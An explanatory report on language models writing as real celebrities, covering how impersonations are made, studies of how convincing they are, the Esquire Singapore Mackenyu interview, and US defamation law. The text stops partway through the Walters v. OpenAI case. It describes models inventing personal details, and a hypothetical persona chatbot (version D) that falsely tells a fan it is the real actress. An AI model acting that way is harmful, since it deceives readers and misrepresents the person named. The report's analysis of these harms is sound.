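# When a language model writes as a celebrity: harms to the person named, harms to readers, and the law and platform rules that apply

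## What a celebrity-impersonation output is

A celebrity-impersonation output is text that a language model writes in the first person under the name of a real public figure who neither wrote nor approved it. Language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn patterns from a very large body of text and produce new text that fits those patterns. A model can write an actress's morning routine, her skincare advice or her thoughts on money and children, even if she has never spoken about any of them. Such text can do harm even though it looks harmless next to a faked political speech, because some readers will follow the advice and the actress will have opinions attributed to her that she never held. Several bodies of law apply to these two harms, most of them older than language models.

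All three elements of the definition matter. The first person makes "I fast until noon" read as testimony from the one person in a position to know, whereas "she reportedly fasts until noon" would be a rumour, and a reader could ask where it came from. The real name links that testimony to someone who can be harmed by it. Readers can't see the missing approval on the page, since a text the celebrity approved and one she has never heard of may be identical word for word.

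An output can be a celebrity impersonation even if what it says is true. A model writing as an actress may correctly guess that she fasts until noon, but she still has not said so in those words. Only some legal claims require a false statement, so it helps to separate whether an output is an impersonation from whether it is false.

### How people produce it

The easiest method is to give the model only an instruction, such as to write a food diary as a particular actress. The model then relies on what its training text contained about her. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) note that the large public record of famous people may make them easier to imitate than ordinary individuals.

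A user who wants a closer imitation can paste past interviews into the prompt. Esquire Singapore did this with the actor Mackenyu's old answers, and *AI ethics and the fake Mackenyu interview* (2026) quotes the magazine as saying it used them "to formulate new responses". Gupta and Ishihara expect wrongdoers to favour putting sample text in a prompt because it takes little technical skill. When they tried it on six recent models, using ordinary Amazon customers' product reviews, most of the models failed to capture the reviewer's style. Gemini 3 Pro did best, but much of its apparent success came from copying sentences and phrases from the samples.

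Fine-tuning trains a model further on a person's own writing, adjusting its internal parameters. In *IMPersona*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) did this with private individuals' text messages. In chats with people who knew the person being imitated, a small open model trained on 500 examples passed for that person about as often as the best model without fine-tuning. The computing cost less than five dollars.

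A persona chatbot offers any of these methods as a service, set up once by its maker to answer as a particular person. Before each reply, it often also retrieves relevant passages from stored interviews, public writing, survey answers or messages. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes these as the raw materials for a "clone" of someone. Character.ai hosts thousands of personas, and a columnist in The Star (2025) tried one that answered as the dancer Maddie Ziegler. The bot gave the columnist a plan for a heist and reminiscences about Ziegler's time on the television show *Dance Moms*.

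A model may imitate somebody's manner but have little information about their life, as is usually the case with a celebrity's private habits. Shi and colleagues asked people to rate on a seven-point scale how human their chat partner seemed. Giving the fully trained model a memory of the person's past messages raised its ratings on personal topics, such as a favourite holiday, from 3.50 to 4.17. On general topics, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, the ratings fell from 3.48 to 3.19.

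### Where the invented details come from

The invented details come partly from the request. An instruction to write as someone is close to an instruction to make things up, since a food diary, for example, has to name meals even if the model doesn't know what the person ate. But models also invent details when the user wants only true ones. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked an open model three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

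Their explanation starts from a simpler task: sorting plausible statements into valid ones and errors. They prove that the share of a model's output that is wrong, err, obeys

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err_iiv (for "is it valid?") is the same model's error rate when it sorts valid statements from erroneous ones and the test set contains half of each. |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of erroneous ones, and δ measures miscalibration, which tends to be small after a model's initial training. Spelling has patterns, so a model can sort it well and seldom gets it wrong. Birthdays have no pattern, and each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one, so the sorting is close to guesswork and the bound implies a high error rate. If a fifth of the birthday facts in the training data appear there exactly once, a model that has had only this initial training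 should get at least a fifth of them wrong.

What an actress had for lunch is a similar kind of fact, and most of her lunches don't appear in the training data. Later training could teach the model not to guess. But Kalai and colleagues observe that most of the tests developers use to judge their models give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so models score better by guessing.

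Fame may make a model more likely to invent facts about a person. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a study by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, examined the inner workings of one of the company's smaller models and found that it declines to answer by default. A familiar name, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan's, switches this default off, while an unknown name, such as "Michael Batkin", leaves it on. The mechanism misfires when the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person, and the model then produces a plausible untruth. *PhantomBench* (2026) treats it as well established that models fabricate more about things that are rare in their training data. What a film star eats for breakfast is likely to be rare in that data, even though the star's name is very common. Anthropic studied plain questions in a single model, so applying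 the result to role-play is an inference, though *CHARM* (2026) offers some support. In that test of 40 real and fictional characters, models often acknowledged that a question lay outside the character's knowledge and then answered it anyway.

Much of the detail a model invents about a person comes from stereotypes. In an example from *The Personalization Mirage* (2026), a model that knew a user was a software engineer but had no information about the user's home described the apartment as modern and functional. When a model writes as an actress and mentions her lemon water, that detail presumably comes from a stereotype too.

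*Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (Renze, 2026) examines 366 daily first-person entries that Renze had ChatGPT draft about her own life for a gift book. An AI auditor checked the central scene of each entry against her memoirs, talks and other records. Twelve scenes checked out, most of them career facts or stories she had told in public for years. Nineteen contradicted the record. Another 227 were half-real, with an invented scene set among real people, employers and places, and 108 had no anchor in the record at all. Children she does not have appeared repeatedly. Two 2026 models, given the same thin inputs, produced 120 entries, and none checked out. When one of the models also received excerpts from her own writing, 10 of 60 did. The study covers only one person, a scene without corroboration may still have happened, and the AI raters disagreed about how many scenes counted as half-real.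 The half-real scenes still matter most, because a reader who recognises the true employer has some reason to believe the rest.

Lifestyle writing suits this process unusually well because its form is fixed. Since 1977, the Sunday Times Magazine has run "A Life in the Day", in which a famous person describes their day in the first person, as told to a journalist. A New Statesman writer who once transcribed such an interview recalls questions including when the subject gets up, whether the coffee is instant or fresh, and how many feet long the dining table is. The "What I eat in a day" format is just as regular. *Young Adults’ Interactions With Food and Nutrition Content on Social Media* describes it as creators, often celebrities or influencers, documenting 24 hours of food and drink. *Healthism online* (Eltink and Bröer, 2023) analysed 37 Dutch videos of this type, and its coding scheme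 could serve as a template. The scheme includes lemon water, ginger tea, avocado toast, a claim about what some food does for the body, a diet such as keto or intermittent fasting, and a look at products the vlogger has bought.

Even what a celebrity really says may go unchecked. Refinery29's *TikTok's 'What I Eat In A Day'* (2021) reports that the magazine Closer took celebrities' word for what was in their fridges, because nobody from the magazine went to look. There is therefore no record that could show an invented breakfast to be false.

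### Neighbours of the definition

Text that imitates a style without naming anyone falls outside this definition. A diary in the breezy voice of a certain kind of actress, for example, attributes nothing to a real person. Locke Lord's *Death By A Thousand Cuts* (2023), a law firm's note on AI and identity, says US copyright law generally allows music in another musician's style. But a person can be recognizable without being named. The same note explains that the law protecting a celebrity's identity depends on whether the relevant public can tell who is meant, so a sufficiently distinctive set of habits might be enough to identify someone.

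Parody is harder to separate because it can have all three elements. In 2015 Amanda Chantal Bacon, founder of the wellness company Moon Juice, gave Elle a food diary featuring bee pollen and "activated cashews". The New Statesman quotes a parody that followed: "Dinner was a bouquet of tulips with my husband." A workable test is whether readers would still recognize the parody if someone copied the text without its headline or label. They would recognize the tulip dinner as a joke, but could mistake a plausible diary for a real one. Deadpan parody of someone whose real diet is already strange will sometimes fail this test, and no definition can prevent that.

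Ghostwriting is very common in celebrity publishing. In Publishers Weekly's *Ghostwriters come out of the shadows* (2021), the literary agent Gail Ross estimates that half the books she sells require a collaborator, and a freelancer writing in The Cook's Cook has worked on more than a dozen celebrity cookbooks. Boston University's *The hidden process behind many genuine celebrities* describes research by Michel Anteby and Nicholas Occhiuto, who interviewed more than 70 ghostwriters and found that the relationship between writer and star includes a third party, the star's "crafted self". So the first-person sentences in a celebrity's book are often written by someone else, but the star hired the writer and is responsible for the result. It is also ghostwriting when a star has a language model draft her diary and then approves the draft.

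An authorised clone is a persona chatbot that the person imitated has made or licensed. Talk2Me (2026) sells one of the doctor and health creator Karan Rajan and calls it "consent-based". The TikTok star Khaby Lame has sold his image rights for the making of AI twins (IP Helpdesk, *Khaby Lame sells his image rights to create AI-powered digital twins*, 2026). Consent can also be indirect. The widower of the actress Suzanne Somers unveiled her clone two years after her death, following a plan the couple had discussed decades before (Ticong, *Suzanne Somers Lives Again as AI Clone Built by Her Husband*, 2025).

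A celebrity who consents to a clone has not approved every sentence it produces, so it can be unclear whether an output counts as impersonation. From May 2023, CarynAI, a clone of the influencer Caryn Marjorie, chatted with fans for a dollar a minute. Users became sexually aggressive towards it and the conversations horrified her, according to The Conversation's *An influencer’s AI clone started offering fans ‘mind-blowing sexual experiences’*. Whether a licence covers such conversations depends on its terms.

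### One diary in five versions

Suppose a film actress, Clara Venning, has never discussed her diet in public. Venning is invented, and so is the supplement Verdalin. A language model writes this:

> I'm up at six and drink hot water with lemon. I don't eat until one, because I fast for eighteen hours a day and have done for years. Lunch is avocado on rye. I take two Verdalin capsules with it, and they're the reason I don't crash at four. Dinner is fish and greens with my daughter, and the kitchen closes at seven.

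The words can reach a reader in quite different ways.

- Version A: a fan asks a chatbot for the diary in Venning's voice, knowing that she had no part in it, and shows it to nobody.
- Version B: a magazine prints it beside her photographs, with a line stating that AI wrote it.
- Version C: the company that sells Verdalin puts it on its sales page as Venning's own words.
- Version D: a persona chatbot under her name produces it when a fan asks what she eats, and answers yes when the fan asks whether this is really her.
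- Version E: a website publishes the diary in the same style with no name attached.

Versions A to D meet the definition, but E does not. In A nobody is misled, but a screenshot without the prompt would mislead people who saw it. In B readers can see from the label who wrote the diary, but they have to guess whether Venning fasts. C adds a seller who profits from the answer, and D adds a conversation, so a fan can go on to ask how long a beginner should fast.

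Similar fakes already exist. Where the Food Comes From's *Food Politics AI Impersonation Alert* (2025) reproduces a post in which the Food Politics blogger reports AI-made videos of herself arguing for skipping breakfast, for fasting and for wellness products. Full Fact's *How academics are being deepfaked on TikTok and Instagram to promote supplements* describes a fake professor recommending a particular seller's menopause probiotic. Those fakes were videos, but a written diary can be faked without any footage.

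### The legal vocabulary

Defamation is a false statement of fact about a person, communicated to others, that damages their reputation. In the United States, a public figure suing for defamation must also prove actual malice, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Actual malice does not require spite. False light is a US privacy claim against publicity that portrays someone falsely in a highly offensive way, even if it does not damage their reputation.

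Other claims concern the commercial use of her identity. The right of publicity, which many US states recognise, lets a person control such use of her name, likeness and other marks of identity. It is state law, and Rijo (2026) points out in *Explaining right of publicity* that its scope varies from state to state. False endorsement is a misleading suggestion that a person approves of, uses or is connected with a product, as in version C.

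Recent US laws and bills define a digital replica as a realistic computer-made imitation of a person's voice or appearance, though the details vary. German law and many other legal systems start from a broader personality right, which lets people control how others present their identity and words, whether or not money is involved.

Three parties may be responsible for the text: the provider, which supplies the model or chatbot; the user, who prompts it; and the publisher, who spreads the result. Version A has a user and a provider but no publisher. In version C, the supplement company publishes the diary, and the provider may never learn that the page exists. Section 230, a US statute, shields online services from most liability for content that comes from others.

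## How convincing the imitation is

An imitation of a celebrity can be convincing in three ways. It may sound like the person, it may say what the person would really say, and readers may believe that the person wrote it. It can succeed at one of these and fail at the others. For example, a model might write a diary in which the fictional actress Clara Venning fasts until one, when in fact she eats breakfast at seven. A fan who doesn't know her habits may still believe the diary, but her sister would catch the mistake even if the tone were perfect.

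No published study appears to have tested whether readers believe an invented celebrity diet or beauty routine is genuine. The closest evidence comes from studies of television debates, literary prose, interviews, product reviews and private messages.

### The Question Time experiment

*Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures* (Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues, 2024) reports an early large test of whether readers believe such text. The researchers took 520 panellists' answers from 30 episodes of the BBC debate programme Question Time and had OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo answer the same questions while impersonating those panellists. The model received the question, the first paragraph of the speaker's Wikipedia article and an instruction to write about 200 words in a conversational tone. A representative cross-section of 948 people from British society then rated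 answers on five-point scales, without being told beforehand that a model had written some of them.

Participants who saw one answer at a time, under the speaker's name, rated the generated answers as more authentic than the real ones, meaning more likely to be what the speaker had said. The effect size was 0.66. The gaps for coherence (1.25) and relevance to the question (1.23) were larger still. These numbers are values of Cohen's d:

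d = (average rating of generated answers − average rating of real answers) / standard deviation of the ratings

The standard deviation measures how widely the ratings spread, so 0.66 means that the two averages were about two thirds of a typical spread apart, not that 66% of people were fooled. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen generated answer would be rated more authentic than a randomly chosen real one about 68% of the time, and more coherent about 81% of the time. If there were no difference, both figures would be 50%.

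Other participants saw the real and generated answers side by side. They still rated the generated one as more authentic, but only slightly (0.22, here measured from the neutral midpoint of the scale). Its leads in coherence (1.04) and relevance (0.84) stayed large. Having the real answer to compare with seems to help people judge authenticity, but someone reading a fake celebrity diary seldom has a real one next to it.

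To check whether people would accept anything that resembled a debate transcript, Herbold and colleagues gave some participants real answers under the name and biography of a different, randomly chosen speaker. Participants found these less authentic than real answers under the right name (d = 0.46) and less authentic than the generated ones (d = 0.71), so they were paying some attention to who was supposed to be speaking. But the biography they saw was the same paragraph the model had worked from, so a generated answer was unlikely to clash with it, whereas a misassigned answer could attribute one party's policy to another party's politician. The control therefore shows that people notice gross mismatches, but not whether they would notice subtle ones. Participants who knew the speaker well gave almost the same ratings as everyone else, although that group was too small to establish the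 differences statistically.

Participants judged about half of the generated answers to differ in content from what the speaker had said, and only about a third to be similar. Whether the content matched had almost no bearing on how authentic an answer seemed (a correlation of −0.16), so an answer could be believed without resembling the real one. Not every mismatch misrepresented the politician's views, because two different answers can both be consistent with them.

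The generated answers also had a recognisable style. They rarely included phrases such as "I think", which the real speakers used often (d = −1.05). They had a more varied vocabulary (d = 1.67), used more abstract nouns formed from verbs and adjectives (d = 1.39) and repeated far more of the question's words (d = 1.81). Three of these gaps are larger than any gap in the participants' ratings, yet Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (PLOS One, 2026) concluded that the stylistic differences had not influenced people's judgments. An automatic classifier did much better than people, sorting real from generated answers with 89% accuracy in the team's preliminary work.

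Two people rated each item, and their ratings were only modestly consistent, with a Cronbach's α of at most 0.55, where 1 is perfect. The averages over 520 answers are therefore more reliable than any single rating.

### From debate answers to diaries

The real answers in this experiment came from panellists thinking aloud on national television, while the model produced finished prose. Herbold and colleagues attribute the gap in coherence to the pressure the panellists were under. A genuine celebrity diary has usually gone through a journalist, ghostwriter or editor, so it should be about as tidy as a model's version. In that comparison, the model would probably lose most of its lead on coherence and some of its lead on authenticity. Readers could still be fooled, because a fake diary only has to seem as genuine as a real one.

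Half of the speakers were politicians. Actors appeared only in a miscellaneous group, with activists and a sports personality, that made up less than 7% of the total. A viewer can compare a politician's answer on tax with the party's position, but most readers have nothing similar to check an actress's diary against. This is a reason to expect them to doubt an invented diary less. Devoted fans are the exception, since they may know an actress's habits better than most voters know a panellist's opinions.

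The model is also old by now, but the evidence from newer models is mixed on whether these results understate the problem. Much depends on how the user sets the model up and on which kind of convincingness a study measures.

### Sounding like the person

The strongest results on voice come from fine-tuning. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared language models with writers from leading US creative writing programmes. Both imitated 50 acclaimed authors, including Annie Ernaux and Salman Rushdie, in excerpts of up to 450 words. Readers compared an AI excerpt with a human one, without knowing which was which, and chose the one closer to the author's style. The readers were 28 experts, trained in the same kind of programme, and 516 college-educated general readers.

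When the models had only instructions and sample passages, experts strongly preferred the human imitations (odds ratio 0.16), while general readers had no preference (1.06). After the team fine-tuned ChatGPT on the complete works of 30 of the authors, the odds ratio rose to 8.16 for experts, equivalent to choosing the AI excerpt 74% of the time, and to 16.65 for general readers, equivalent to 80%. The ratios make preferences look more lopsided than they are because they divide the odds that a reader picks the AI excerpt by the odds that the reader picks the human one. Training the model and generating a novel's length of raw text cost a median of $81 per author. A companion study, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), also reports that experts switched to preferring AI text after fine-tuning.

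The experiment compared the AI with other imitators, not with the authors themselves. It therefore shows that a fine-tuned model can sound more like Ernaux than a skilled human mimic does, but not that readers would mistake the result for Ernaux's own work. Success did not depend on how much text an author had supplied, but all of these authors had a body of published writing. Most film stars have not written many books, and a single memoir may be too little. If a ghostwriter wrote the memoir, the model would learn the ghostwriter's style, although that may be the only version of the star's voice that readers know.

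Without fine-tuning, language models still imitate ordinary people's writing poorly. Gupta and Ishihara tested six models, some from late 2025, on Amazon reviews. They counted an imitation as successful if authorship software placed it close enough to the reviewer's own texts. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 32.5% of the time, largely by copying. Claude Opus succeeded 2.5% of the time, Grok 4.1 Fast 1.5%, and the other three models never did. Detailed style advice in the prompt made little difference. Reviewers who wrote consistently were easier to imitate, but those with a distinctive style were not. If the same holds for celebrities, a distinctive way of talking does not make a star easier to imitate.

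How convincing an imitation is depends heavily on the kind of text. Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, gave models five writing samples from each of 400 everyday authors, plus a summary of what to write. Software that checks whether two texts share an author accepted at least 95% of the imitated news articles and emails, between 50% and 66% of the forum posts, and only about a fifth of the blog posts. Most of the match in the news articles must have come from subject and format, because the software still accepted 93% to 94% of them when the models received only the summary. Celebrity lifestyle features also have a rigid format, so a model may need very little of the star's own style to produce one that looks right, while the star's personal blog would be harder to imitate.

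### Saying what the person would say

The closest work to celebrity lifestyle text deals with interviews. For *InterviewSim*, Li, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues (2026) collected 23,536 interview transcripts from 1,000 public personalities, the largest group from film and television. They asked GPT-4.1 to answer questions from each person's most recent interviews as that person would, and had three other models judge the answers against what the person had said.

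The main test covered 100 heavily interviewed people. When GPT-4.1 was given only a person's name, between 7% and 20% of its answers contradicted known facts about that person, depending on the judge. Giving it 1,000 of the person's earlier interview answers reduced this to between 6% and 12%. The rate was under 3.5% for questions about values and goals, but roughly 16% to 23% for questions about social identity, such as a person's background and roles. Film, television and music figures generally had the highest rates of any profession.

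These rates are a minimum for how much the model made up, because the judges marked answers "neutral" when the known facts neither confirmed nor contradicted them. An invented detail, such as what the person ate for breakfast, would normally be marked neutral. The similarity scores better show how little information the model had. On a five-point scale of similarity to the person's real answer, where 3 means moderate overlap, the name-only answers averaged between 2.2 and 3.3.

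Fine-tuning was very effective for voice but made the facts worse. When Li and colleagues trained a small open model separately on each person's interviews, its match to the person's personality traits rose from 74.8% to 77.8%, but its rate of contradictions also rose, from 14.7% to 16.6%. This is unfortunate for readers, who can judge whether a celebrity sounds like herself but can rarely check details such as her diet.

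Other attempts to predict what a particular person would say have done no better. Wellyanto and colleagues describe 19 studies by Peng and colleagues, who built digital twins of people from more than 500 survey answers each. The twins' responses correlated only weakly with the real people's (0.20, where 1 would be a perfect match). The errors can also be specific. The AI-drafted memoir that Renze audited repeatedly made false claims about an adult car crash, ocean sailing experience and her medical treatment. A reader trying to copy a star's health regime would be relying on this kind of detail.

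### Whether readers or software can tell

People have some chance of spotting an imitation of someone they know personally, but very little chance if the person is a stranger. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Turing Test*, used ten years of one volunteer's private messages to build several imitations, then asked people to rank the imitated replies and the volunteer's real one by how likely each was to be genuine. Seven acquaintances put the real reply first more often than any imitation. Five strangers, who had read only a basic profile of the volunteer, preferred some of the imitations to the real replies. This is only a case study, with twelve judges and one volunteer, but fans are in much the same position as the strangers, since they know the outline of a star's life without knowing the star personally.

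Even friends cannot reliably tell a person from an AI imitation. Wellyanto and colleagues had 20 friends and colleagues of one researcher chat with both the researcher and an AI imitation. Thirteen correctly identified the researcher, which could easily be chance. People can also struggle to recognize their own writing. In *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics*, Davoudi, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) asked Twitter users to rate AI tweets written in their style, and mixed in two of each user's real tweets as a check. Seven of the 19 participants failed the check.

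Most detection studies test whether readers can tell if a human or a machine wrote a text, which is an easier task, but readers do badly at that too. *When Detection Fails* (2025) reports that 250 people were right 54% of the time about social media posts from fine-tuned models, when guessing would give 50%. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), participants recognised 67.3% of the human posts but only 43.0% of the AI-altered ones, because they tended to assume a person had written what they were reading. A celebrity's name and photograph above the text would presumably strengthen that assumption.

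Detection software does far better, as long as nobody has fine-tuned the model. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment, the commercial detector Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted literary imitations but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones, and it never flagged a human text by mistake. Gupta and Ishihara trained classifiers to attribute each review to humans or to a particular one of six models, and the classifiers were right about 87% of the time. Other results vary with the model and the genre. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the detector GPTZero classified 54% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's imitated emails as human, but almost none of GPT-4o's imitated news articles.

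An editor or platform that runs the check can therefore probably detect a fake diary that someone made with an ordinary chatbot. But a detector can only estimate whether a machine wrote the words, so somebody still has to ask Venning whether the diary is hers. The detector would flag a diary that she had drafted with ChatGPT and approved, and it would pass a fake that a human had written from scratch.

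## Invented words and the reputation of the person named

An editor who asks Clara Venning whether a diary is hers can stop a fake before it appears. If nobody asks, she has to live with whatever the text attributed to her. The false attribution can hurt her in several ways, and the law protects her much better against some than others.

The simplest harm is a false statement of fact. If Venning eats breakfast at seven, the line about not eating until one is untrue, and she could prove it. An opinion she never held is harder to disprove. Suppose the model, writing as her, adds that women who give up on fasting lack discipline. Nobody could check that sentence against the facts of her life, but readers who resent it will think less of her.

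The US Supreme Court recognised both injuries in Masson v. New Yorker Magazine (1991), a case about altered quotations. Its example was John Lennon's remark that the Beatles were more popular than Jesus. If a journalist had invented the remark, the Court reasoned, it could have harmed Lennon whether or not the Beatles really were more popular, because people would have believed he said it.

When a model invents a private feeling for a celebrity, such as grief for a parent, only she knows what she felt, and to correct the invention she would have to make her real feeling public. Bad advice under her name harms her when readers follow it and get hurt. For example, a reader who faints on an eighteen-hour fast may blame her. The journalist Julia Angwin complained of a related harm to her professional reputation after the writing tool Grammarly offered AI editing advice under her name.

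Any of these inventions also burdens her with denying it. If she says she doesn't fast, people will ask what she does eat, which she had chosen to keep private. If she says nothing, some people will assume the diary is accurate. A persona chatbot makes this much worse, since it can tell every fan something different and she will never see most of it.

### Esquire Singapore's interview with Mackenyu

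Mackenyu is a Japanese-American actor who plays the swordsman Zoro in Netflix's *One Piece*. He posed for an Esquire Singapore cover but was too busy for the interview, and he didn't answer the questions the magazine emailed him. With a deadline coming, the staff used Claude and Microsoft's Copilot to generate answers from his past interviews. The resulting article, Esquire Singapore's *Mackenyu in Resonance* (2026), appeared on 6 March.

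The magazine explained its method before the first question and printed "(AI)" in front of Mackenyu's name at every answer. A German magazine was much less open in 2023, when it billed an AI-written interview with the racing driver Michael Schumacher as his first since his accident. Apart from the labels, the Mackenyu piece reads like any other celebrity interview. In the AI's answers, Mackenyu used to worry that he would disappear if he stopped working, has played the piano since he was little, and has a dog that snores like an old man. A remark about fatherhood comes with "(laughs)". The real Mackenyu is a father and plays several instruments, so a reader can't tell which details came from his old interviews and which the software made up.

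One of the imitation's answers was about his late father, the martial arts star Sonny Chiba, and described the goal as not to match him but "to make him proud". Kotaku (2026) objected to this passage more than to anything else in the piece, and The A.V. Club's *Esquire Singapore's One Piece "interview" mashes up AI slop and ghoulishness* also said the editors should have cut it. The magazine later added a note saying it had removed a question about the father because of its sensitivity. MustShareNews' *Esquire S’pore publishes AI-generated ‘interview’ with Japanese actor Mackenyu, sparks backlash online* identified this as the "make him proud" passage. But that passage was still on the magazine's page in July 2026, so the editors had apparently removed a different exchange.

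Mackenyu told Boys by Girls in a real interview that his father, Chiba, had warned him, "no one will help you in front of the camera." The warning is specific and a little bleak, whereas the AI's answer could have come from the son of almost any famous actor.

Hardly anyone objected for the first few weeks. In early April, fans and the gaming press noticed the article, and a YouTuber with nearly 18 million subscribers made a video about it. CARMA, a media intelligence company, classed 83.3% of the online reaction as negative and 2.2% as positive, according to Marketing-Interactive's *Esquire SG responds to AI-generated Mackenyu interview backlash*. These figures cover only people who posted, and most of their anger was at the magazine. Mackenyu seems to have gained sympathy. Kotaku quotes a fan page reminding its followers that the answers were not his. He had made no public comment when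 MustShareNews covered the story.

Esquire Singapore told Marketing-Interactive that using AI was a "deliberate creative decision". The issue's theme was "Echoes", and the magazine wanted to explore what remains of a celebrity's persona when the person is absent. It also pointed out that it had been transparent. The magazine gave a more ordinary motive in the article's introduction. It had photographs and needed something to print with them.

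Critics replied that disclosure didn't solve the problem. The journalist Nicole Clark, quoted in PC Gamer's *Magazine generates fake AI interview with One Piece actor Mackenyu*, complained that everything except the disclaimers looked like a typical interview. Ross, in *Claude to the rescue*, a column for the publishing trade, accepts that the magazine wasn't passing the answers off as real, but doubts it would ever have hired a human to make up an interview and then said so. The objection is a good one, because disclosure answers the charge that the magazine deceived its readers but not the charge that it made up Mackenyu's remarks about his dead father without asking him. Most of the law described below deals with deceiving readers.

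### A defamation claim, premise by premise

To win a defamation case in the United States, Venning would have to show that the text states a fact, that it is about her, that someone else received it, that it is false, that it damages her reputation, and that the defendant was at fault. Versions A (the fan's private request), B (the labelled magazine page) and D (the persona chatbot that insists it is Venning) are useful tests of these requirements. Suppose the real Venning has breakfast every day.

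The Supreme Court held in Hustler v. Falwell (1988) that a public figure who sues over a parody for emotional distress must prove a false statement of fact made with actual malice. In 1983 Hustler magazine had printed a mock interview, styled as a Campari advertisement, in which the preacher Jerry Falwell described having sex with his mother in an outhouse. The jury rejected Falwell's libel claim because no reasonable reader would have taken the interview as fact, according to the think tank AEI. It awarded him damages for emotional distress, but the Supreme Court overturned that award.

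The Falwell interview used a real name and first-person answers, as a model's imitation of a celebrity does. It was legally safe because it was unbelievable. A diary about lemon water and fasting is easy to believe, so the magazine in version B would have to rely on its label. Masson gives some support for this, because the Court said that readers normally take words in quotation marks to be the speaker's own, but may not if the work is openly a docudrama or openly recreates conversations from memory.

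But the label doesn't make clear whether Venning really fasts. If the magazine also said, as Esquire Singapore did, that the AI worked from real interviews, a reasonable reader might well conclude that the habits were real and only the wording was new. A court could rule either way on version B. Version A fails here because the fan knowingly asked for an invention. Version D passes easily if the fan has no reason to doubt the chatbot's assurance.

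**About the plaintiff.** All three versions name Venning, so there is little doubt about whom they describe. This requirement can matter when a model mistakes one person for another. The law firm Quinn Emanuel describes Battle v. Microsoft, in which Bing's AI summary merged the aerospace educator Jeffery Battle with a convicted terrorist named Jeffrey Battle. The court sent the dispute to arbitration in 2024 and did not rule on the point.

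**Publication.** In defamation law, publishing a statement means communicating it to at least one person other than the person it is about. The magazine in version B clearly did this. Versions A and D each reached one fan, but it is less clear who communicated them. The law firm Benesch asks whether the publisher of a chatbot's reply to a prompt is the platform, the user or nobody. The question is most awkward in version A, where the fan requested the words at issue. A fan who later posts a screenshot has clearly published the statement.

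**Falsity.** The Masson case began with Janet Malcolm's New Yorker profile of the psychoanalyst Jeffrey Masson. She had taped more than 40 hours of interviews with him, but several of her quotations weren't on the tapes. In one of them, Masson said that senior colleagues had treated him like an "intellectual gigolo". On tape he had said, more mildly, that he was too junior for important analysts to want to be seen with him. The Court held that changing a speaker's words, even deliberately, does not make a quotation false in defamation law unless the change materially alters the meaning. It found that a jury could see such a change in the gigolo passage and in most of the other disputed quotations. After a second trial in 1994, however, a jury found for Malcolm.

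Since there is no tape to check an invented diary against, a court would presumably compare it with Venning's actual habits and views. If she fasts for sixteen hours rather than the eighteen given in the diary, the difference probably isn't material. If she eats breakfast, the difference is material, and all three versions contain a falsehood. Version D also contains the chatbot's statement that it is Venning, which would be false even if the model had guessed her whole diet correctly.

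A defamation claim over invented lifestyle text is most likely to fail on damage to reputation. Many people fast, and few readers would despise Venning for it. The claim could be stronger if she were the public face of an eating disorder charity, because the same diary would make her look like a hypocrite.

The actor Clint Eastwood won a case on roughly this theory. In 1993 the National Enquirer printed an "exclusive interview" that he had never given. The quotations were mostly inoffensive, but Eastwood argued that his fans would think him a hypocrite for discussing his private life with a tabloid, or assume that he needed the publicity because his career was over. A jury awarded him $150,000, and a federal appeals court upheld the award in Eastwood v. National Enquirer (1997). He had sued for invasion of privacy and misuse of his name, so the case is not strictly a defamation precedent,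 but it shows that merely appearing to have given an interview can harm a star. The label protects the magazine in version B from this argument. Version D is more exposed to it, because fans may think less of an actress who seems to discuss her diet with strangers.

**Fault.** As a public figure, Venning must prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence. The Enquirer had bought its interview from a freelancer, and the appeals court was not persuaded that the editors knew he had made it up. But they did know that Eastwood had never spoken to the Enquirer, and they presented the piece as if he had, which was enough to prove actual malice.

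The editors in version B can't easily claim ignorance either. They know that a model produced the line about fasting and that nobody checked it. In St. Amant v. Thompson (1968), the Supreme Court said that a defendant's claim of good faith is unlikely to persuade when, for example, the defendant made up the story. Printing a factual claim while knowing that a machine made it up seems very close to that. In version D, an operator who instructed the chatbot to say it was Venning knew that this was false. If the model gave that answer without being instructed to, perhaps no human knew. In version A, nobody intended to tell anyone anything about the real Venning.

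Version D therefore gets furthest, and a claim over it could still collapse because the diary is too bland to damage her.

### Why OpenAI won the Walters case

Courts have only begun to apply these rules to text that a model invented. The first US case against an AI developer over such text, Walters v. OpenAI, ended in Georgia on 19 May 2025. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* sets out the facts. Frederick Riehl, a journalist at AmmoLand.com, was using ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit that a gun-rights foundation had brought against the attorney general of Washington state. ChatGPT accurately summarised the parts of the complaint he pasted in, but when he gave it a link instead, it replied that it couldn't open documents. He kept trying, and it eventually produced a summary that falsely said the lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling from the foundation. Riehl was affiliated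 with the foundation and had his own copy of the complaint. He knew within about 90 minutes that the story was false, and he never published it.

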